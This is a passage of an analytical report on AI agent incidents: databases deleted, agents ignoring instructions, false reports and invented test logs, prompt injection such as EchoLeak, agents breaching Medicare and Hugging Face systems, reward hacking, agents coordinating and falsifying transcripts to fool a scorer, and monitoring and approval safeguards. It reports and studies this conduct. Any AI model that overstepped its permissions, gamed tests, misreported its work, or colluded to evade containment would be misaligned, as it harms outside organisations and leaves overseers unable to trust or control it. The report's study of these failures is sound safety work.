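They then compared InjecAgent's cases with the registry's 12 "surfaces", the kinds of system or component in which incidents occur. The benchmark covered three of them, with 434 cases each for workplace assistants and browser agents and 186 for coding agents. It had none for the other nine, which include memory stores, consumer chatbots and systems of several agents. It also didn't test for failures that happen without an adversary, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a customer's database when no one was attacking it.

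InjecAgent is meant to measure prompt injection, so this is hardly a fault in the benchmark. It becomes a problem when a company treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. The count of three surfaces depends on some judgment about how to group the tools. Every case runs in the same generic test software, so a literal count would give one surface. This audit covers only one benchmark, chosen as an example, so it cannot show how well all the available tests cover accidents.

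Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for accidents by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and the means of recovery, without adding any attacker's text. A tester might leave a powerful token in an unrelated file, give the agent a password that doesn't work, and see what it does. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* similarly criticizes tests for coding agents for mostly checking whether the code works or whether the agent resists misuse, and rarely checking what else the agent changed.

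### What the records leave out

The three tests for a difference in kind need information that these collections mostly lack. The first depends on what a script or employee with the same access would have done, but the registry lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown" in all 487 records. The third depends on whether the usual safeguards would have failed. In 390 of the records, the sources do not describe how any control performed, so a reader cannot tell whether an approval step was missing, badly designed or ignored.

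Better record-keeping would fill only part of this gap, because companies seldom report cases where a safeguard prevented an incident, such as an approval step that stopped a deletion. Wang and colleagues note that their two databases also do not record whether there was a checkpoint, how many actions the system took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

The collections are more useful for the second test, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an agent took an odd step. But the documentation is often incomplete here too. GitHub users frequently leave out their exact prompts, sometimes for privacy, so it can be hard to tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or received a confusing one.

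Mistakes in the original accounts can also carry over into the collections. Wang and colleagues describe the emails in Summer Yue's inbox as "irreversibly deleted", although the agent reported that it had only trashed or archived them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* quotes an agent's statement that it had "tried to blame the user" and presents this as revealing what went wrong. Such after-the-fact confessions are weak evidence, as in the PocketOS and Replit cases. The study also attributes ignored instructions to the model's internal attention mechanism, which nobody can observe from a bug report.

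The mix of publishers also distorts the registry's figures. A single independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of the 75 involved realized harm. Without that site, the share of records with realized harm rises from 24 to 31 per cent. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40 per cent. The registry's searches were also in English, which its authors think may have limited its coverage of other countries.

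Commercial interests could also affect the results. The registry's authors work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and so benefits if agents look dangerous. They acknowledge that this is a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling cases. However, they repeatedly warn against using their counts to measure risk, which would be unexpected in a sales pitch, and readers can check each record against its source. Most of the researchers on the Reddit study work for Microsoft, which sells AI agents and owns GitHub, so it may benefit if agents look safe.

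### Failure types that recur in all four

In two of the collections, the most common type of incident is an agent going beyond what someone had asked or allowed. This type accounts for 261 of Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents, and the 221 constraint violations in the GitHub collection are largely the same thing. The Reddit collection has 863 cases of agents ignoring an explicit instruction and 498 of agents doing work outside the task. The registry has no comparable count, but it includes agents that published material without being told to, and Replit's deletion during a freeze.

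All four collections also contain harmful actions that an agent took before anyone could stop it, or that nobody could properly undo. These include the destructive operations on GitHub and the destructive commands in the registry. Reddit users complained that agents took consequential steps without asking. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 42 incidents had no effective repair, and 20 of those involved agents operating at high autonomy.

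Exposure of private information is less frequent but appears in every collection. There are 44 GitHub reports of leaked secrets and 163 Reddit cases of exposed information. The registry and Wang and colleagues both include a case in which Microsoft Copilot returned material from GitHub projects after their owners had made them private. Replit's deletion also appears in two collections. Because of this overlap, agreement between the collections is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no incidents.

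False reports by agents are prominent only where users describe their own experience. They are the third-largest group on Reddit, and the GitHub collection has 53 cases of fabricated evidence, such as invented test logs, in addition to its deception label. Wang and colleagues have no separate category for false reports. Their closest category, errors that nobody noticed in time, has 152 incidents, many of which are just mistakes in a finished document. The registry's closest heading covers people who rely too much on false or mistaken output. The difference may come from the sources. A journalist writing about a deleted database starts with the loss, while a user who spent hours with the agent also remembers being told that everything was fine.

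Records of older automation failures also include many cases of destroyed data. They include no scripts that disobeyed an instruction, but employees sometimes do, and many of the complaints in the collections of AI agent incidents resemble those employers have about employees.

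## Do AI agents fail more often than people and scripts?

The collections can't be used to compare failure rates, because they record only failures. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of tasks attempted, and the registry's 487 records could have come from ten thousand tasks or ten billion.

Suppose a company's employees and its AI agent both make changes to live systems for a year. The numbers in this table are invented.

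| Invented figures | Employees | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes attempted | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents | 20 | 100 |
| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 2 | 1 |
| Total cost of incidents | $20,000 | $1,098,000 |
| Cost per change | $2 | About $11 |

The agent causes five times as many incidents as the employees, so it would look much worse in a list of incidents, but it fails half as often per change. It looks worse again when severity is counted. All the employees' incidents and 98 of the agent's cost $1,000 each, while the agent's other two destroy customer data and cost $500,000 each. If those two had been ordinary incidents, the agent's incidents would have cost $1 per change. The cost comparison therefore depends on two events in 100,000 changes, and another year might easily have had none or four.

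Comparing agents with scripts is harder than comparing them with people. A nightly script runs 365 times a year, but it repeats the same commands, so a year without trouble is much weaker evidence of reliability than 365 different tasks done well. People also write scripts for jobs whose steps they can specify in advance, and tend to give agents the rest. A lower failure rate for scripts might only reflect easier work.

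### A company that doubled its output

The best real evidence comes from programming, where companies already count attempts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

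By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Some of the growth may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

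To check whether quality fell, they counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one. Reverts as a share of all pull requests stayed flat or fell slightly. They estimate that each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times the earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. As in the invented example, there were more reverts but fewer per pull request, in this case by about a fifth.

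This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a crude measure. Engineers can fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and someone has to notice the fault before either happens. People became less likely to notice faults during review, because the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, although automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

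After the announcement, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. This doesn't mean that AI-written changes were less likely to need undoing.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Most of the gain came in newer code, so a company with mostly old software might have seen different results.

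### Other evidence on stability

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, tracks teams' change failure rate. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) defines this as the share of deployments (releases of new code into use) that fail, so more deployments alone would not raise it. DORA's 2025 research found that teams using more AI still tended to have less stable delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). Google attributes this to faster development exposing weak testing and other weak controls later in the process.

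*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, summarises DORA's newer report on the return on investment from AI. In that report's model, the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent after adoption. This figure is modelled, which makes it weaker evidence than a measured one. A rise of this size also need not mean that individual changes have become riskier. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, a deployment of five changes fails 4.9 per cent of the time, and one of six fails 5.9 per cent of the time. Teams that use AI to put more changes into each deployment could therefore see this rise even if their code is no worse than before.

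The same post reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242 per cent and monthly incidents by nearly 60 per cent. Both can be true of the same teams only if their number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would contradict the throughput gains the post describes. The two figures probably come from different data. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a nearly identical rise in incidents per pull request, 242.7 per cent, and a 54 per cent rise in bugs per developer, using the company's own 2026 data on 22,000 developers.

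Taken literally, Faros AI's figure means that incidents per pull request more than tripled, whereas He and colleagues found a flat revert rate. Both results could be right because they measure different things at different companies. But Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about what they aren't measuring. Its figure also covers all merged changes, not just AI-written ones, so it can't show whether the AI-written changes caused the extra incidents.

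Direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written code mostly count faults in the code rather than failures in use. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites two from companies that sell checking tools. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-authored ones. Apiiro reported that developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues as those who did not, but the developers using AI may also have written far more code, which is the problem the table illustrates. Academic results are mixed. He and colleagues cite one study that found people rewrite agents' code more often, and a controlled experiment that found AI-assisted code no harder for later developers to maintain.

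Even with a denominator, the choice of what to count can change the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few prolific people whose AI-assisted work goes unreviewed could produce this pattern. The first result is more useful for estimating how much AI code goes unreviewed, while the weighted result is better for judging whether a typical developer skips review for it.

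That study found traces of AI use in only 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so some of the changes counted as human in such comparisons are probably AI-assisted. If AI-written changes do fail more often, these comparisons would understate the difference.

### Rates from the companies that make agents

Pull requests also leave out the commands an agent runs directly on a live system. The PocketOS deletion was a single API request, so a revert rate would not include it. The companies that make agents can see such commands, and two have published self-reported figures from monitoring them.

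SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI spent five months monitoring tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of its internal coding agents' runs. About 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most about one alert per 20,000 trajectories, though this estimate is rough because one conversation may contain several trajectories. Many alerts came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower, unless the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees separately reported, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out problems that both the monitor and employees missed.

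Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares coding agent sessions in which the user approves actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, where an automated check approves them. Among sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Serious harm here means harm at least as severe as, for example, deleting rows from a production database.

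Those percentages apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review. Without knowing what share of sessions was flagged, nobody can turn the 2.4 per cent into a rate for ordinary use. If the systems flagged one auto-mode session in 1,000, the rate of serious harm they detected would be 24 per million sessions, and if they flagged one in 100, it would be 240.

Anthropic also writes that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include an action that auto mode blocked. That isn't a failure rate either, because auto mode can block harmless actions. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked 0.4 per cent of them. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions would have almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

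The same tests used 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user intended. Anthropic collected the two sets separately, so the ratio between them, about half a per cent, is not a failure rate. None of these figures has a human equivalent, because neither company has published results from running the same monitors on employees' own command histories.

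### How many of Amazon's outages count as AI incidents?

Calculating a failure rate also requires a reliable count of failures, and people can disagree about which failures to attribute to AI. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see their account information or prices for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

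Someone cut "Gen-AI assisted changes" from a briefing note before the meeting about these outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the Financial Times' account of the original note, which listed those changes as one of several factors in a "trend of incidents". The Financial Times saw both versions, Roytburg writes, and CNBC also reported the deletion.

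Amazon accepts that AI was involved in one of the incidents but not that AI caused it, and says that none involved AI-written code. According to the same statement, an engineer in that one incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. That fairly explains why the damage was large, but the AI tool's bad advice was plainly part of why the error happened. An engineer reading the old wiki directly could also have been misled, but might have noticed its age.

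The same week can therefore have several AI incidents if we go by the first draft of the note, one if we count any use of an AI tool, or none if we count only AI-written code. Amazon drew a similar line after the Kiro outage, which it also called user error.

Records can also preserve early accounts that are later disputed. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry, attributes outages in both the online store and Amazon Web Services to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies both claims and says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial reporting. Counting the entry without noting this would treat a disputed account as settled.

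Even an agreed count of AI failures would need a baseline. *AI in engineering*, a podcast from DX, a company that measures developers' work, puts AI's share of merged code at more than half. If AI-written changes were exactly as safe as the rest, AI would still be involved in roughly half of the failures that code changes cause, so we will soon learn little from the fact that an outage involved AI.

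Amazon also laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026, by Roytburg's figures. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, objected that the company's promised peer reviews depend on the kind of staff it has been cutting. If outages did become more common, a shortage of experienced reviewers could be part of the reason. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews. This would help with either cause.

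### What is known, and what would settle it

No one has shown whether AI agents fail more or less often per task than people or scripts. At one company, the revert rate for code changes that went through some review stayed flat while output doubled. Wider evidence links AI use with less stable delivery but doesn't show that AI-written changes are the cause. No one has published a failure rate for agents acting directly on live systems that could be compared with a human one. It is reasonable to expect total incidents to rise as companies give agents more work, unless the failure rate falls as fast as the volume grows.

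Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A company like the one He and colleagues studied could link each incident in its records to the change that caused it, then compare how often changes of similar size and difficulty caused incidents, depending on who or what wrote them. Reviewers would identify the cause of each incident without knowing who or what wrote the change, so that their opinions of AI didn't affect the count.

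To compare failure rates on live systems, a company could randomly assign suitable tasks to agents and employees with the same permissions, and to scripts where the steps are predictable enough. Random assignment matters because managers would otherwise choose which jobs to trust to an agent, which could bias the comparison. The company would define incidents and severity before starting, and log every task, including those without incidents.

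The worst failures would still be hard to measure this way. If an agent destroyed a database once in every 100,000 tasks, a company would need to record about 300,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Comparing the agent's rate with the employees' would take many more tasks. Few companies have that much data, but OpenAI's monitoring already covers tens of millions of runs.

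## Which AI agent incidents have no counterpart in older automation?

A failure can be new even if it is rare, so we can examine this question without the missing failure rates. There are three serious candidates: an AI agent may obey text planted by an outsider, find its own way around an obstacle, or cooperate with other agents without anyone arranging it. Each resembles something in older computing or ordinary workplaces, and the disagreement is mostly about how closely.

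### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Outsiders got programs to misuse their authority long before language models existed. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that folder.

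The company kept its billing records in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the location for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy blames the fact that the compiler "serves two masters", and does not say whether the customer meant any harm. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's authority to write debugging notes and its own to write statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which it was using, a position that makes a program a confused deputy.

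The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write debugging notes anywhere in the folder, but some people might have a right to put theirs there. Least privilege would have protected the bills by letting the compiler write to only the one file of its own that it needed, but a customer could still have made it overwrite the statistics in that file. Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own authority. The customer would give the compiler a "capability", which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer without permission for the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give.

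### Data that a program treats as a command

In a related kind of failure, a program executes as a command something that should only be information. Melissa, a macro virus that spread in March 1999, travelled inside a Word document. When someone opened the document, the macro could email copies to the first 50 entries in their address book. The recipients knew the sender and thought they were getting something to read.

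SQL injection is an attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types part of a command, the database may run it. The remedy is to send the website's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database doesn't run the text as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

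David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that nobody can repair prompt injection in the same way. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text it receives, and it receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV through the same channel.

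Developers can train a model to prioritize the real instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. Some of these measures make an attack harder, but blocking known phrases is particularly weak because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. David C points out that the measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". This is an expert's judgment about what is likely, and he accepts that somebody may find a better answer.

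In June 2025 researchers demonstrated such an attack, known as EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An email from outside could cause Copilot to send private data to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything in the email, but the leak happened only when the user next asked Copilot for something. The attack worked because Copilot could read a stranger's text and the user's private data in the same session, and could also send information out. Melissa spread among real users, but nobody documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Kumar and colleagues therefore record it as a demonstration, although the paper describing it calls it a "real-world exploit".

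The answer on the first test is yes, because a badly written program with the same access could also have leaked data on an outsider's command. The answer on the second is no, because databases were already treating data as commands in the 1990s. People make a similar mistake when they pay a fake invoice, although a recruiter who found a hidden line in a CV demanding approval would probably ignore the demand and think less of the candidate.

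Prompt injection looks new on the third test. The remedy that worked for SQL injection is not available, so the remaining option is to limit the damage. David C recommends assuming that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This is close to Hardy's idea that authority should come with the request.

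The rule restricts an agent more than a compiler, however. The compiler's author could see which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging notes, and could give each the right authority. Once an agent has read both its user's request and a stranger's email, nobody can reliably tell which of them led to its next action, so the restriction has to cover everything the agent does afterwards in that session. An assistant could summarise a stranger's email but could not then send the user's reply with a confidential file attached, although many people want an assistant so that it can do both.

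### When the planned route is blocked

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but agents have also overstepped their limits without one. PocketOS's agent searched for a token when its own credential did not work. In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies reached the systems of organisations unrelated to the tests.

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI says the model did not access any personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company learned about the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

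Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the Medicare breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that it might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not sent an email about it.

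Kwon's description suggests that weak protection on the Medicare portal helped make the breach possible, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation. An older script that copies every page it can reach on a website will also copy pages the owner forgot to protect, but it does so because its author told it to fetch everything. How unusual the Medicare case is depends on whether the agent came across an open page or worked to get past a barrier, and "not super-sophisticated" could describe either.

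In 122 runs of its cyber security tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about one in twelve. If the actions had been independent, they would have been spread over about 18 runs, so an agent that took one was apparently more likely to take another. The numbers are small, though, and these were tests of hacking ability. An agent that reconciles invoices would have much less reason to take such actions.

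One of the institute's findings is harder to match with anything older. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), an Anthropic model created fake online identities to try to get a developer to approve malicious code. Criminals do this, but professional security testers have a written agreement that limits whom they may target. A tester who tried to deceive a stranger outside the exercise would probably be fired and might face prosecution, so the answer on the second test is yes.

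In a more familiar kind of incident, an agent running on OpenClaw, the software that trashed Summer Yue's emails, published an attack on a maintainer, a person who decides which contributions a software project accepts, after he rejected the agent's code. The agent could do this without breaking into anything because it was able to publish online without anyone's approval. The harm was to the maintainer's reputation.

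The second answer is no, because people whose code is rejected have been writing angry posts for decades. Such a post is still odd behaviour for an agent that is supposed to be working for someone else, since few employees would publicly attack a business contact without asking their manager first. A lot depends on the owner's standing instructions. If they encouraged the agent to defend itself, it followed a bad instruction, as scripts often do.

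### Why would an agent do this?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this behaviour to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, so if an agent succeeds by cheating and the developers don't notice, training makes it more likely to cheat again.

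OpenAI found an example in its training runs. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original through a flaw in the test, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Before doing so, it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed and concluded that it only needed to solve the task.

Machine learning programs were exploiting flaws in the goals they were given well before modern AI agents. About ten years ago, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It could exploit only that game, whereas an agent with a command line and an internet connection can exploit anything within its reach. Employees also game their performance targets, and the usual advice is to set better ones. OpenAI is trying to set better goals in training, but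 it admits that some hacks still occur as tasks become more complex.

### Were the tests just badly set up?

Anthropic and Meta both attributed breaches by their models to an ordinary cause, misconfigured evaluations, which makes the breaches process failures. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

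This is a good explanation if the agent could not tell that the target was real. Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a practice system, but someone has entered the wrong address and the agent reaches a real company. The agent is doing its assigned job on the wrong target, as DigitalOcean's automated test did. A script written for the same exercise would have attacked the same company. The answer to the first question would be yes, and the answer to the second would be no.

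But a configuration error explains only what an agent could reach. TechTarget also describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an unintended internet connection and used it to search GitHub for answers instead of solving the problem. A script with the same connection would not have used it. A student in an exam might well have, so this kind of failure is not new among people.

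The answer to the third question is no for nearly all of these cases. An agent on a test machine without internet access cannot reach Medicare or deceive a developer, and an approval step would have stopped the post about the maintainer. These safeguards were missing or misconfigured.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 incidents is harder to explain as a configuration error. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

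The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

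The behavior began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that could not open a file during a training run left a note on a shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agents used this service to install software, and it did not keep their activity separate. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the habit carried over to agents it meant to keep apart.

By July the agents had developed a division of labour. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The agents recruiting for these experiments put pressure on those that had little left to lose.

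### A cheat that could not have worked

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. To pass, an agent had to produce a "flag", a piece of data that is supposed to prove it has broken into the target. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

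METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

Several things made the break-in possible. The shared service let agents notice and contact each other, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed online, and Hugging Face's own systems also had previously unknown flaws.

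Transcripts that METR read show that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group. One wrote that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then "Yet goal solution." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity to be malicious. Reports published before METR read the transcripts had suggested that the agents may not have understood what they were doing. A few weeks earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

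Agents wrote this reasoning before or during the attack, so it is better evidence than the confessions written after the database deletions. It shows that those agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise, which rules out the simplest version of the misconfiguration reply in their case.

METR's inquiry also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had no access to the main model, and they had so much material that they used AI agents to analyse much of it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The broad account is well supported because OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face all describe it, but the percentages based on sorting the messages are rougher.

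### From the Morris worm to a swarm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread without causing much trouble, but it infected the same machines again and again, and thousands of them became too slow to use. Almost forty years before the attack on Hugging Face, then, many copies of a program were already doing damage their author did not intend.

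The worm is a precedent for the scale of the incident, but a poor one for how the agents worked. Every copy followed the same fixed instructions, and Morris had written the code that broke into other computers. One copy could not discover something useful and tell the others. OpenAI had told its agents to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, share their discoveries or appoint coordinators.

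Groups of people are a closer match. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, employees under pressure from aggressive sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for this. The agents at OpenAI also faced a target they could not meet, and more than one of them looked for a way to cheat. Unlike the bank's employees, the agents broke into another company to find out how their results were checked.

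The agents were also unusually quick to agree. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent joined in. In a group of seven hundred people, several would probably have objected and someone would probably have told a manager. The agents probably agreed because most of them were copies of one model.

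### Missed warnings

The case for an old kind of failure rests on what OpenAI's staff did before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI's own timeline is quite candid:

- In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that there had been unauthorised internet access.
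- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the test. Staff on call linked the activity to agents using the shared service to communicate, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, staff discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses.
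- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the importance of the message board.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July.

This resembles the unread emails at Knight Capital. Stopping the tests on 27 June until someone understood the message board would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI also made an old mistake when it gave many agents a shared credential. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

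But what happened after the repair of 5 July is evidence that this incident differed in kind from failures of older automation. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, closed the route that the agents had used and restricted what they could ask the service to do. That might have been enough to stop a faulty script, which would have kept trying the closed route and failing. These agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Human intruders also look for another way in, but companies don't usually design a test machine on the assumption that the software being tested will behave like an intruder.

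Some agents also falsified records that investigators would normally rely on. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries about what an agent had done. The attempts it found were small and were aimed at deceiving the automated scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. An ordinary program falsifies its own logs only if somebody writes it to do so. The closer comparison is with dishonest employees, who are the reason auditors prefer records that employees cannot edit.

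Other safeguards were not in use, so the incident is not evidence that they would have failed. OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its products on some of the agents' transcripts, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another test, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI ran both tests itself after the incident, and it has good reason to reassure its customers.

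The answer to the first test is no, because neither a script nor 700 ordinary employees with the same access would have attacked Hugging Face. The answer to the second is yes. Human intruders had used the individual moves before, but here programs with separate jobs organised themselves into a group, and members gave up their own chances of success for it. The answer to the third is partly yes, because the agents escaped isolation that should have contained ordinary test software, but heeding the June alarm probably would have stopped them. This incident comes closer to a full difference in kind than any other examined so far.

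OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. OpenAI also describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. This failure requires many agents and somewhere for them to leave each other messages, so a car rental firm with one coding agent could not suffer it. A company that runs hundreds of agents on shared systems meets both conditions, and will probably give some of them a task they cannot finish eventually.

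## With access held fixed, does the choice of model change what happens?

PocketOS used one model on one occasion, so nobody knows what a different model would have done with the same stray token. Researchers can answer that kind of question with a controlled test, in which they give several models the same environment, task, tools and permissions, and count how often each does something harmful or forbidden. If excess access were the whole cause of these incidents, the counts should be about equal, apart from chance. Access can't explain a larger difference, because every model in the test has the same access.

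Part of the explanation may be a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, with no claim about its motives. Ability also matters, since a model may do no damage only because it isn't skilled enough.

### An attack that nobody requested

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, compared three OpenAI models for the UK AI Security Institute. They used 100 difficult hacking exercises and ran each one five times. The instructions listed the networks that the model was allowed to attack. The public internet was not on the list but appeared to be reachable. The model also received notes from earlier in the exercise recording that everything it had tried so far had failed. This made it tempting to complete the exercise by attacking an outside developer whose software the target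 might be using.

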